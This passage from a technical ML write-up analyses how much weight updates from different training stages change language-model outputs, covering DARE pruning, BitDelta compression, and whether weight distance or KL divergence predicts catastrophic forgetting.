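The continued pre-training update, in the first row, changed the outputs slightly less than a random update of the same length. All eight reinforcement-learning updates had a leverage between 388 and 1,508. The four DPO updates ranged from 378 to 22,570, which covers the entire reinforcement-learning range, so knowing that an update came from DPO still leaves a 60-fold uncertainty about its leverage.

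After pre-training, how much the outputs change per unit of weight change depends mostly on the combination of signs in the update, meaning which weights increase and which decrease. Giving the entries of the Tülu 3 update random signs would reduce its effect on the outputs by a factor of almost 10,000, without changing the update's length or the size of any entry.

### A low-leverage update can change the outputs more

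Leverage describes the effect per unit of squared length. For updates from the same checkpoint, the total change in outputs is roughly proportional to

leverage × (relative displacement)²

Olmo 3's chat fine-tuning and its general reinforcement-learning run both started from the released base model:

- fine-tuning: 5.7 × 0.162² = 0.150
- reinforcement learning: 1,508 × 0.00064² = 0.00062

Fine-tuning changed the outputs about 240 times as much as reinforcement learning did, because it moved the weights 250 times as far. But reinforcement learning changed the outputs about 265 times as much per unit of squared weight change.

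The same calculation gives 0.78 × 0.371² = 0.107 for Olmo 3's continued pre-training, less than for fine-tuning, although the weights moved more than twice as far. This comparison is less reliable because it assumes that random updates of a given size are equally disruptive at both checkpoints and applies the quadratic approximation to a very large update.

That approximation fails once the probabilities change substantially. Raising "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 requires its logit to rise by about 2.2, for which the formula gives a divergence of 0.60. The exact value, given in the first section, is 0.51 or 0.37, depending on the direction of the divergence.

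Shiromani tested how far the quadratic approximation holds for real updates by scaling them down and checking whether the divergence still grew with the square of the length. For most of the preference-training and reinforcement-learning updates, it did so up to full length. For Olmo 3's fine-tuning updates, the approximation held for only the first 3% of the length on encyclopedia text and 10% on mathematics. Beyond that point, the estimate can still have the right order of magnitude. For two other fine-tuned models, whose weights had moved by 12% and 16%, the actual divergence was 1.2 to 2.1 times the quadratic estimate. An error of that size would not reverse the comparison above between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

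The quadratic approximation, in which divergence only rises along a straight line from the starting weights, can fail completely in pre-training. Shiromani followed a straight line between two checkpoints of a 160-million-weight Pythia model. The divergence rose to 2.66 at 30% of the distance, then fell to 0.40 at the end.

A leverage near 1 describes the sensitivity to a small movement along the line between two checkpoints, so it doesn't make pre-training equivalent to noise. Moving all the way along that line leads to another working model, whereas moving the same distance in a random direction becomes more and more destructive.

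### Leverage falls as fine-tuning moves further

The released updates differ so much in length that length alone could explain part of the gap in leverage between stages. Shiromani tested this with the Qwen2.5-0.5B runs that kept an fp32 copy of the weights, measuring leverage every 50 steps. The last column gives the final KL divergence as estimated from the leverage, the displacement and the measured effect of random updates on this model.

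| Training | Learning rate | Leverage, step 50 | Leverage, step 600 | Final displacement | Estimated KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 267 | 35 | 0.0013 | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 59 | 8.0 | 0.0060 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 21 | 6.7 | 0.037 | 0.9 |
| Preference training | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 728 | 509 | 0.00032 | 0.005 |
| Preference training | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 198 | 92 | 0.0029 | 0.08 |
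| Preference training | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 65 | 25 | 0.030 | 2 |

The estimates for the highest learning rate are rough, because those updates are long enough to strain the approximation.

Leverage fell in every run, but total divergence still grew. In fine-tuning at the middle rate, leverage fell roughly as displacement to the power −1.38, so doubling the displacement multiplied the divergence by about 1.5, instead of the 4 that constant leverage would give. A plausible reason is that training settles the most sensitive directions first, and later movement accumulates in directions that affect the outputs less.

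At the same displacement of about 0.001, preference training had only two to four times the leverage (output change per unit of weight change) of fine-tuning. For Olmo 3's chat model, it had about 1,080 times the leverage, but fine-tuning had also moved the weights 183 times as far. If leverage were inversely proportional to distance, the difference in distance would explain all but a factor of six. In Shiromani's fine-tuning runs, leverage varied as distance raised to a power between about −0.7 and −1.7, so distance might explain as little as a factor of 40 or the whole gap.

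In reinforcement learning, by contrast, leverage stayed between 200 and 320 in three runs on grade-school mathematics while the distance grew. It also stayed between 480 and 620 across 13 published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from step 200 to step 2,600.

Number formats also affect leverage. Fine-tuning without an fp32 copy of the weights gave a leverage of 6.8 at a displacement of 0.002, compared with 32 when the software kept the copy.

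### Reproducing a released update

The released preference-training update of OLMo 2 1B has a leverage of 1,452. Shiromani repeated the published recipe twice and got 1,447 and 1,504, so the recipe reproducibly gives a high value.

It isn't typical of DPO, however. Shiromani also trained the same starting checkpoint with a plain DPO recipe. At the same displacement, leverage was about 1,490 in the repetitions of the published recipe, roughly five times the 237 to 311 in three plain runs.

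Further runs of 600 steps showed which settings were responsible. The published recipe uses a length-normalized loss, which averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens instead of adding them. Replacing it with the plain loss, which also had a different β setting, reduced leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3. Replacing the preference data reduced it by a factor of 1.8, and shortening the maximum text length had almost no effect. Batch size also mattered with the published loss and data. At a constant learning rate and a displacement of 0.0004, leverage was about 2,240 with batches of 128 pairs and 500 with batches of eight. In runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the plain loss, the same change in batch size made little difference.

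### Late pre-training on different kinds of text

Pre-training's leverage depends on the text used to measure it. Shiromani measured it over windows of about 30,000 to a million steps at the end of Olmo 3's main pre-training. Leverage ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 on prose and from 0.6 to 25 on mathematics and code. In the shortest of these windows, it was 1.3 on web pages, 0.77 on chats, 3.8 on code and 25 on mathematics. Over a window of only 814 steps, it was 15 on web pages and 750 on mathematics.

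A few positions cause much of this excess. In the longer windows, 1% of the positions in the mixed text accounted for 21% to 72% of the total. The noisy quadratic model of training predicts a leverage of 1 on every kind of text, so it doesn't explain the readings on mathematics and code. Shiromani suggests that the weights were still drifting in a consistent direction. The model may still have been learning about mathematics and code, but the measurement can't distinguish useful learning from other changes at those positions.

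Leverage also depends on the checkpoint where it is measured. For one 43,000-step update from Pythia-1.4B, it was 1.19 at the end of the update and 0.21 at the start.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how both outputs and weights changed late in pre-training. For five Pythia models between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared weight distance grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The KL divergence grew more slowly, as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33. At a power of 0.2, doubling the number of steps raises the divergence by 15%.

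Shiromani's figures for Pythia-1.4B are consistent with this. Between 1,000 and 16,000 steps after step 100,000, the squared distance grew by a factor of 7.3 while leverage fell by a factor of 7.2, from 3.16 to 0.44, so the estimated divergence hardly changed.

In the noisy quadratic model, weights soon stop drifting in sensitive directions but keep drifting in insensitive ones. This is a better reason to expect many different weight settings to produce the same outputs than the one Kishino and colleagues suggest, which is that a network's hidden units can be reordered, because training doesn't normally swap units.

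### Choosing a direction with less side effect

If some directions change the outputs much more than others, a developer could look for an update that improves one task while leaving other outputs alone. Jung and colleagues calculated the best small update under two limits, one on its length and one on the estimated KL divergence on a reference text. When both limits matter, its direction is

−(F + aI)⁻¹g

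where g is the gradient of the loss on the new task, F is the Fisher information on the reference text, I is the identity matrix and a is a positive number set by the two limits. Compared with following the gradient alone, this shrinks movement in directions to which the reference outputs are sensitive.

Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 1, but their Fisher values are 100 and 1. An update of length 0.1 straight down the gradient lowers the task loss by about 0.14 and causes a divergence of 0.25. If each gradient is first divided by its Fisher value (a = 1), an update of the same length moves almost entirely along the second weight. It lowers the loss by 0.10 and causes a divergence of only 0.005, which is 71% of the loss reduction with 2% of the divergence.

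Jung and colleagues use this result to select fine-tuning examples whose combined gradient approximates the ideal direction. In tests on programming, medical questions, emotional support and instruction following, they report competitive gains on the new task with less change on the reference outputs.

In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also use the quadratic to limit drift. According to Shiromani, they measure task improvement per unit of output change, whereas leverage measures output change per unit of weight change. They state in their subtitle that "only direction matters" in fine-tuning instruct models. The quadratic alone doesn't support such a strong claim, because doubling an update in any sensitive direction still quadruples the estimated divergence.

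### What KL on a fixed text can miss

The choice of text also affects the leverage measured for later training stages. Tülu 3's reinforcement-learning update had a leverage of 1,476 on a short file of worked mathematics problems and 112 on encyclopedia text. Kishino and colleagues found that different random samples from the same large text collection gave consistent divergences, but they did not test other kinds of text.

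KL divergence also doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. The preference-training updates of Olmo 3's chat model and Tülu 3 moved the weights almost equally far, and both had very high leverage. On 150 grade-school math problems, Olmo 3's score fell from 76.0% to 70.7% after its update, while Tülu 3's rose from 74.0% to 82.7%. Chance could account for some of the difference on so few problems, but neither leverage nor displacement indicates which score should rise.

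Similar divergences can come from different kinds of change. Kishino and colleagues estimated a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text between 66 fine-tuned models and the models they came from. Storing the weights of 50 models in an 8-bit format produced a median of 0.44. Developers fine-tune a model to change its behavior, but they use 8-bit storage to save memory and hope that the behavior stays the same.

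Small changes at each token can add up over an answer. Jung and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the probability of any unwanted set of outputs can rise by at most √(KL/2) on average. At a KL divergence of 0.005 per token, the probability of an unwanted next token can rise by at most 5 percentage points on average. But if that divergence held throughout a 500-token answer, the total would be 2.5, and the limit for the whole answer would be above 100%, which is too high to be informative.

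Measuring output change on a fixed text also misses changes in the answers the model writes itself. In Shiromani's test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning, scored 8% on 200 problems from MATH-500, while the model it started from scored 49%. The test stopped every answer at 768 tokens, and only 10% of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached a final result by then. Fine-tuning had made its answers so much longer that the score was a poor measure of its ability to solve the problems.

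## Predicting how much of an update can be dropped

Leverage, measured against a baseline of the update's own entries with random signs, predicts how much DARE's random dropping will disturb a model's outputs. Shiromani derived this prediction from the quadratic approximation to KL divergence and tested it on six released models.

### To first order, dropping changes nothing

Tang and colleagues explain DARE's success through the loss. For a small change to the weights, the loss changes by the sum of each weight's change times its gradient. Let S be the sum of Δᵢ times the gradient over all entries of the update. If DARE's choice of entries is unrelated to these products, the fraction p that it drops accounts for about pS, and the rest for (1 − p)S. Dropping removes pS, and rescaling adds the remaining part multiplied by p / (1 − p), so the change in loss is

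(1 − p)S × p / (1 − p) − pS = 0

In a test on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, researchers multiplied some entries by a factor a, rather than dropping them, and adjusted the others to compensate. When they chose the entries at random, the GSM8K score stayed between 75.4 and 76.4 for values of a from 0.5 to 1.5. When they chose the entries whose product with the gradient was negative, the score fell to 26.8 at a = 0.9 and to almost zero at the other values tested.

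Like the proof about expected outputs, this account doesn't depend on the drop rate or the size of the entries, so it can't explain WizardCoder's failure. It leaves out how the gradient changes as the weights move. The new gradient depends on which entries DARE dropped, so the products do too, and this produces a second-order term that doesn't cancel.

### The second-order damage

Let rᵢ be the error that DARE causes in entry i. It is zero on average, and its average square is the variance given earlier, which is Δᵢ² × (1 − k) / k when DARE keeps a fraction k of the entries. The expected divergence between the pruned model and the full fine-tuned model is then

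½ × (sum over all i and j of Fᵢⱼ × average of rᵢrⱼ)

DARE decides on each entry independently, so the average of rᵢrⱼ is zero unless i and j are the same. Only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix remains:

expected KL ≈ ½ × (1 − k) / k × (F₁₁Δ₁² + F₂₂Δ₂² + … + FₙₙΔₙ²)

Giving the entries random signs cancels the off-diagonal terms in the same way, so ½ times the sum in brackets is also the average effect of the sign-flipped updates. Dividing by the update's own divergence, ½ΔᵀFΔ, gives the relative damage:

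relative damage ≈ (1 − k) / (k × ρ)

where ρ is leverage against the sign-flipped baseline. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the update (0.1, 0.1) causes a divergence of 0.019 and has ρ = 1.9. At k = 0.5, DARE either doubles or removes each entry, so each error is 0.1 or −0.1, and the expected divergence is 0.01, or 53% of the update's own. The update (0.1, −0.1) suffers the same damage of 0.01, but that is ten times its own effect of 0.001.

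Deng and colleagues proved a bound for a single layer that contains the same factor, in the form √(p / (1 − p)). The bound limits the error in one output of that layer but does not cover how that error affects later layers. The Fisher matrix also accounts for later layers, so ρ can reduce the prediction for a whole model to one number.

### Predictions and measurements

Shiromani applied DARE to six updates with values of ρ from 0.6 to 1,012, keeping 50%, 10% or 1% of the entries. The damage is the divergence between the pruned and unpruned models, as a share of the divergence the whole update causes. Results from two random draws per setting differed by 1% to 21%. The figures for three of the updates follow.

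| Update | ρ | Entries kept | Predicted damage | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 474 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| | | 10% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| | | 1% | 21% | 22% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training | 1,012 | 50% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| | | 10% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| | | 1% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4 | 50% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| | | 10% | 49% | 53% |

The damage to the preference-training update was 1.75 times the prediction at every keep rate, probably because DARE adds its noise to the trained model, while ρ describes the starting checkpoint. Random updates changed the trained model's outputs 1.68 times as much as the starting checkpoint's, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

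Where the predicted damage was below about 50%, the measured damage was within a factor of 2.1 of the prediction. The largest gap was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose fine-tuning moved the weights by 12% of their length. Its damage was already 2.1 times the prediction with half of the entries kept. The quadratic formula is no longer accurate once the predicted damage passes about 100%. At a keep rate of 1%, the two longest updates suffered less damage than predicted, probably because divergence stops growing quadratically once a model is ruined.

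For the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3's thinking model, where ρ is 3.0, the formula predicts 33% damage when DARE keeps half of the entries and 300% when it keeps a tenth. Shiromani did not test this update, and the 300% figure is best read as a sign that DARE will fail.

Yu and colleagues found that most Wizard models could lose 90% of their updates, which seems to conflict with this, but those updates were much shorter. If Llama 2's weights have a typical size of about 0.02, as estimated earlier for Qwen2.5-0.5B, WizardMath-13B's update is about 2% as long as the weights, compared with 15% for Olmo 3's. Leverage falls as fine-tuning moves the weights further, so WizardMath's ρ may be closer to the 18.4 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which moved by 1%. Test scores can also hold up despite considerable divergence if the most probable answers stay the same.

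### Choosing a keep rate

Solving the formula for k gives the smallest keep rate for a tolerated relative damage ε:

k = 1 / (1 + ερ)

| Update | ρ | Keep rate for 10% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 preference training | 9,844 | 0.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B reinforcement learning | 474 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4 | 35% |
| Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning, thinking | 3.0 | 77% |
| Olmo 3 mid-training and long-context extension | 0.82 | 92% |

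Knowing the training stage would be a poor substitute for measuring ρ. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could lose 65% of its update and Olmo 3's thinking model only 23%, although both went through fine-tuning.

### In what sense small entries help

Halving every entry of an update cuts both the divergence caused by the update and the divergence caused by DARE's noise to a quarter. The relative damage stays the same because ρ depends on the pattern of the entries, not on their overall scale.

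Shrinking an update's entries reduces the absolute damage from dropping a given share of them. If an update has ρ = 3 and a divergence of 0.02, dropping 90% of its entries would cause damage of about 0.06. With the same pattern and entries a tenth as large, the damage would be only 0.0006. The noise would still be three times as large as the update's own effect, but too small to hurt the model's other abilities. Small entries therefore protect the rest of the model, but preserving what the update added depends on a high ρ.

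Longer training makes an update harder to compress. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average absolute value of the update's entries grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and compression methods that had worked on the shorter runs did much worse on the longer ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to larger absolute errors. Leverage probably also fell, as it did in Shiromani's fine-tuning runs, and that would have increased the relative damage.

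### Smaller rescaling factors

The second-order formula also shows why Deng and colleagues got better results at high drop rates with a smaller multiplier than DARE's. Let c be the share of the original update that remains on average, which is k times the multiplier, and let D be the relative damage under ordinary DARE. The damage becomes

(1 − c)² + c²D

The (1 − c)² term is the damage from weakening the update, and c²D is the remaining noise. Their total is smallest at c = 1 / (1 + D), where it equals D / (1 + D). If D is 2%, the best c is about 0.98, which is almost the same as DARE. If D is 300%, the best c is 0.25, and the damage falls from 300% to 75%. The model would then keep only a quarter of its update on average, so a better multiplier limits the damage but doesn't fully preserve the fine-tuning.

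Deng and colleagues chose the multiplier either by maximizing the score on labeled validation examples or by minimizing the change in the last layer's outputs on a single unlabeled batch. With 99% of WizardMath-7B's update dropped, the multiplier chosen with the unlabeled batch gave a GSM8K score of 34.0%, almost as good as the 35.6% from validation examples. For MetaMath-13B, choosing the multiplier on validation examples raised the score from zero to 44.7%, compared with 72.3% for the full update. BERT's best multiplier on SST-2 corresponds to c = 0.30. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, it was about 55, or c = 0.56.

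### Continued pre-training

For Olmo 3's mid-training and long-context extension, ρ is 0.82. Dropping 10% of the update should therefore cause an error of about 13.5% of its output change, and dropping half should cause an error of more than 100%. By the rough calculation in the previous section, an error of 13.5% would be about 23 times the whole output change from Olmo 3's general reinforcement-learning run.

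The true damage would probably be higher, because the quadratic approximation was already too low for a smaller change. Dropping 10% of the update at random adds noise a third as long as the update, or about 12% of the weights' length. At 6.5% of the weights' length, the divergence was about twice what Shiromani would have got by scaling up quadratically from 30% of the distance.

Shiromani did not measure Code Llama or Sailor, so applying these figures to them is an inference. Code Llama's training took more than 100,000 steps, and ρ was between 0.76 and 4.2 over windows at least that long at the end of Olmo 3's main pre-training. If Code Llama's ρ was similar, the effect of dropping 10% of its update would be 3% to 15% of a very large output change. The typical error in each weight would be about 0.01, roughly half the size of a typical weight. That is far outside the range where the approximation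 holds, so WizardCoder's collapse is unsurprising, although the formula could not have predicted a score of exactly zero.

If ρ = 1, the predicted damage to Sailor-7B would be 11% with 10% of the update dropped and 43% with 30% dropped. These figures are the squares of the 33% and 65% errors estimated earlier, which were lengths. Sailor's Vietnamese scores fell moderately with 10% dropped and collapsed with 30% dropped.

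A short run of continued pre-training may tolerate much more dropping. ρ was 14 over the last 1,000 steps of Pythia-1.4B's pre-training and 616 over the last 814 steps of Olmo 3's main pre-training, although a few positions in the test text account for most of the Olmo 3 figure. This may help explain why DARE did no harm in Song and Utiyama's merges, which used updates from only 2,000 steps, mostly at small scales.

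### Choosing which entries to drop

When ρ is high, dropping entries at random usually works better than dropping the smallest ones, because the update's effect comes from many small entries that reinforce one another. In Shiromani's measurements of Tülu 3's preference-training update, removing about two thirds of the non-zero entries, starting with the smallest relative to their weights, cut the estimated output change to 24% of the original. The damage must be at least 26%, because the square roots of the removed and remaining entries' effects must add up to at least the square root of the whole update's effect. Dropping two thirds at random, with rescaling, should cause only 0.02% damage.

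When ρ is near 1, the entries hardly reinforce one another, so removing some of them loses little more than their own small effects. Deng and colleagues compared four methods on MetaMath-llema-7B, whose large update appears to include continued pre-training. One of the methods, WANDA, ranks each entry by its absolute size times the length of the vector of inputs it multiplies. The table gives GSM8K scores, compared with 64.5% for the full model.

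| Entries dropped | Smallest entries | Lowest WANDA scores | Random, no rescaling | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 52.5% | 51.0% |
| 30% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 6.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 54.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |

DARE did slightly worse than random dropping without rescaling, as the formula for other multipliers predicts. At ρ = 1, dropping 30% of the update loses 30% of the output change without rescaling and 43% with it.

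The natural importance score for an entry is ½FᵢᵢΔᵢ², the divergence caused by removing that entry alone. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) describes the equivalent score for pruning whole weights and reports that it worked much better than random pruning on an image-recognition network. A weight's Fisher value depends on the size of its inputs and on how sensitive the model is to the output that the weight feeds into. WANDA approximates part of the score because it uses the size of the inputs, but it leaves out this sensitivity.

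### One bit per entry

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, compressed updates without dropping anything. For each weight matrix, they stored only the sign of every entry and one number α, the average absolute entry:

compressed Δᵢ = α × sign(Δᵢ)

This takes about one bit per entry instead of 16. They then adjusted the α's so that the compressed model's logits matched the fine-tuned model's on 800 short samples of web text.

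If the entries follow a bell curve, BitDelta's squared error is 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the update's squared length. DARE produces the same error by dropping about 27% of the entries, which saves far less space. BitDelta's small error probably explains why it worked on fine-tuned models of up to 70 billion weights. With BitDelta, WizardLM-13B's GSM8K score went from 42.4% to 41.6%, and the 70B Llama 2 chat model's score went from 47.6% to 48.8%. The exact sizes of the entries seem to matter little. When Tang and colleagues kept the signs but drew the sizes at random around the same average, their models did about as well as with BitDelta.

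BitDelta also works poorly after long fine-tuning runs. Li and colleagues tested several methods on OpenMath2, a mathematics model that scored 88.9% on GSM8K. BitDelta reduced the score to 39.2%. At twice BitDelta's storage, random pruning gave 9.7%, keeping the largest entries gave 45.6% and WANDA gave 50.3%, so the advantage of importance-based pruning is not limited to continued pre-training. Their own method, D-QRELO, stores the signs as BitDelta does and adds a low-rank approximation of the remaining error. It scored 84.8%, also at twice BitDelta's storage.

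## Does weight distance predict what a model forgets?

Training a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Among runs that start from the same checkpoint and follow the same training recipe, those that move the weights further tend to forget more. This pattern is much less reliable across runs that use different training methods or data, or that start from checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training.

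### The case for staying close

A model whose weights have not moved has forgotten nothing. Its outputs also change smoothly with its weights, so a short enough move can't do much harm. This reasoning leads to the distance penalty, an extra term in the loss:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × ‖w − w₀‖²

Here w₀ is the starting weights, w the current weights, and λ the strength of the penalty. Each weight settles where the pull of the new task balances the pull back to its starting value. Elastic Weight Consolidation (2017) multiplies each weight's squared change by that weight's Fisher value on the old task, so weights that hardly affect the old outputs can move more freely.

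Researchers also cite short distances as evidence that a method causes less forgetting. *RAFT* (2026) compares a new fine-tuning method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on SmolLM3-3B. The new method produced a smaller average relative displacement (0.0458, against 0.0524) and preserved more of the model's general abilities. The comparison is reasonable because both runs started from the same checkpoint. But the new method also changed the training data and added distillation, so the shorter distance may not be why the model forgot less.

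### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well weight distance and other measures predict forgetting. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools. They scored each model on six unrelated tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-weight model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

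At the same score on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on the old tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them as it improved the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics. The trade-off looked the same in fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

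To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train about 60 times with each method. They first trained it on two tasks together. One was to name items of clothing in pictures, and the other was to answer a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a 4. They then trained it further on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at naming clothing.

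The parity task has many perfect solutions, some much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose the network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. Reinforcement learning rewards all even answers equally, so it can raise each of them to 20%. The KL divergence from the new probabilities to the old ones is then 0.11. One of the supervised versions taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit, which is also always right about parity but gives a divergence of 1.71.

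The table shows how well a fitted curve predicted forgetting from each measure, across all the methods. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. L1 is the sum of the absolute weight changes, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value of an update.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old model to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model to old | 0.93 |
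| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Networks whose weights changed a lot sometimes forgot far less than networks whose weights changed little. KL divergence predicted forgetting much better, even though Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only on the new task's inputs, with no pictures of clothing.

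They also worked out which labels would give perfect parity answers with the least KL divergence from the starting network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of the solution it reaches.

The table is weaker evidence about language models. It describes a network with about 536,000 weights. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report only the fit for KL divergence, which had a lower R² of 0.71. The table also omits ordinary L2 distance, which relative displacement uses. The Fisher-weighted distance probably used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, since the full matrix would have about 290 billion entries. If so, it did not account for how changes in different weights reinforce or cancel each other.

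The low R² for weight distance was calculated from results pooled across methods, so it doesn't rule out that weight distance predicts forgetting within a single method. A measure can predict forgetting well within each method and still fit the pooled results badly if the methods follow different curves. Shenfeld and colleagues saw separate curves for hidden activations.

### Later tests of the KL result

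*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Reinforcement learning again changed the outputs less and caused less forgetting, but the correlation was 0.52 across all models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models first trained for safety and then fine-tuned on GSM8K scored lower on both safety and helpfulness as their KL divergence grew.

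The evidence in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) is mixed. On one dataset, higher KL divergence went with more forgetting in both models tested, but on a biomedical dataset it often went with less. Each correlation is based on only six runs, so even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared 27 LoRA updates to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each run, the model learned to imitate a frozen copy of itself that had extra help, such as a worked solution or a rephrased question. The change in old-task scores had a rank correlation of −0.188 with KL divergence per token and −0.480 with KL divergence summed over whole answers. The negative correlations mean that runs with more divergence tended to forget more.

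The two figures differ because the average answer length ranged from 5 to 622 tokens across runs. One model had a divergence of 4.10 per token but answered in about 5 tokens, for a total of 20.6. Another had only 0.09 per token, but its much longer answers brought the total to 40.4. The old-task average never changed by more than 3 points, so there was little forgetting to predict. Davion and Rui trained only one model in each condition, and they measured divergence from the new model to the old, the opposite direction to the best predictor in *RL's Razor*.

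Divergence on a new task is also not mathematically guaranteed to predict forgetting. *TMS* (2026) uses the same standard inequality as Jung and colleagues to bound the change in average score on a set of old tasks, but the bound depends on divergence on the old tasks' prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound and argues that limiting divergence on the new task protects an old one only if the two tasks have similar data.

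*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that measuring a model's changes on generic text can be misleading about forgetting. It compares LoRA with a memory that responds to particular short sequences of tokens. On generic text, the memory changed the model's internal representations by 6.1%, while a version of LoRA changed them by 30.3%. Yet the loss on previously learned tasks rose more with the memory (0.69) than with LoRA (0.46). Changes measured on the old tasks' inputs did track the forgetting.

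Outputs may also be similar despite internal damage. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned a science question task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the attention heads behind the model's earlier abilities.

### Longer pre-training makes the same distance more harmful

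How much a given weight change harms a model also depends on the starting checkpoint. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned several OLMo-1B pre-training checkpoints on the same chat data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, a test of school science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint then did about as well as one with half as much pre-training.

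This reversal did not appear in 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500, so the larger models may not have been trained long enough for their size.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate was falling, so the later ones differed in more than the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run's learning rate fell all the way to zero. They then tried two ways of moving the weights by a similar distance in every model:

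- **Random noise.** They added noise of a fixed size to the weights, scaled for each layer. The longer a model's pre-training, the more its perplexity on web text rose.
- **Fine-tuning.** They fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and sentiment, at fixed learning rates from 4 × 10⁻⁶ upwards. In the 30-million-weight models, the L2 distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the length of pre-training. Yet at a given learning rate, perplexity on web text rose more in the models with longer pre-training.

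With large enough noise or learning rates, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of longer pre-training. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, long pre-training still worsened perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, Python code and two of the classification tasks.

For small random noise with a standard deviation of γ per weight, the average rise in loss is

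½ × γ² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

The same noise therefore raises the loss more when a model is in a more steeply curved region of the loss surface. This formula explains only part of the effect, because larger weight changes raised the loss well above its prediction.

Springer and colleagues explain the reversal with a two-layer linear network, which learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the pre-training loss by σ², but noise then adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 1 gives a net decrease of 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 gives a net increase of 0.06. Stopping training before the network learned the weaker pattern would therefore have left the loss after noise lower.

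In the same network, a distance penalty keeps fine-tuning from fully learning the new task. Suppose pre-training has learned a pattern with strength 1, and the new task needs strength 3. With a penalty coefficient λ, fine-tuning ends at a strength of (3 + λ) / (1 + λ), which is less than 3 for any positive λ.

| Penalty λ | Final strength | Pre-training loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
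| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

If pre-training had stopped before learning this pattern, its strength would have stayed at zero and the pre-training loss would have been 1. Learning the pattern therefore helps to preserve pre-training performance only if λ is above 1, and a penalty that strong leaves the new task less than half learned. In practice, a penalty may interfere less with learning the new task. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, for example, one changed BERT's score by less than half a point. The penalty in this model applies to the product of the two weight matrices, which determines the outputs. It therefore limits output change, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a penalty on individual weights.

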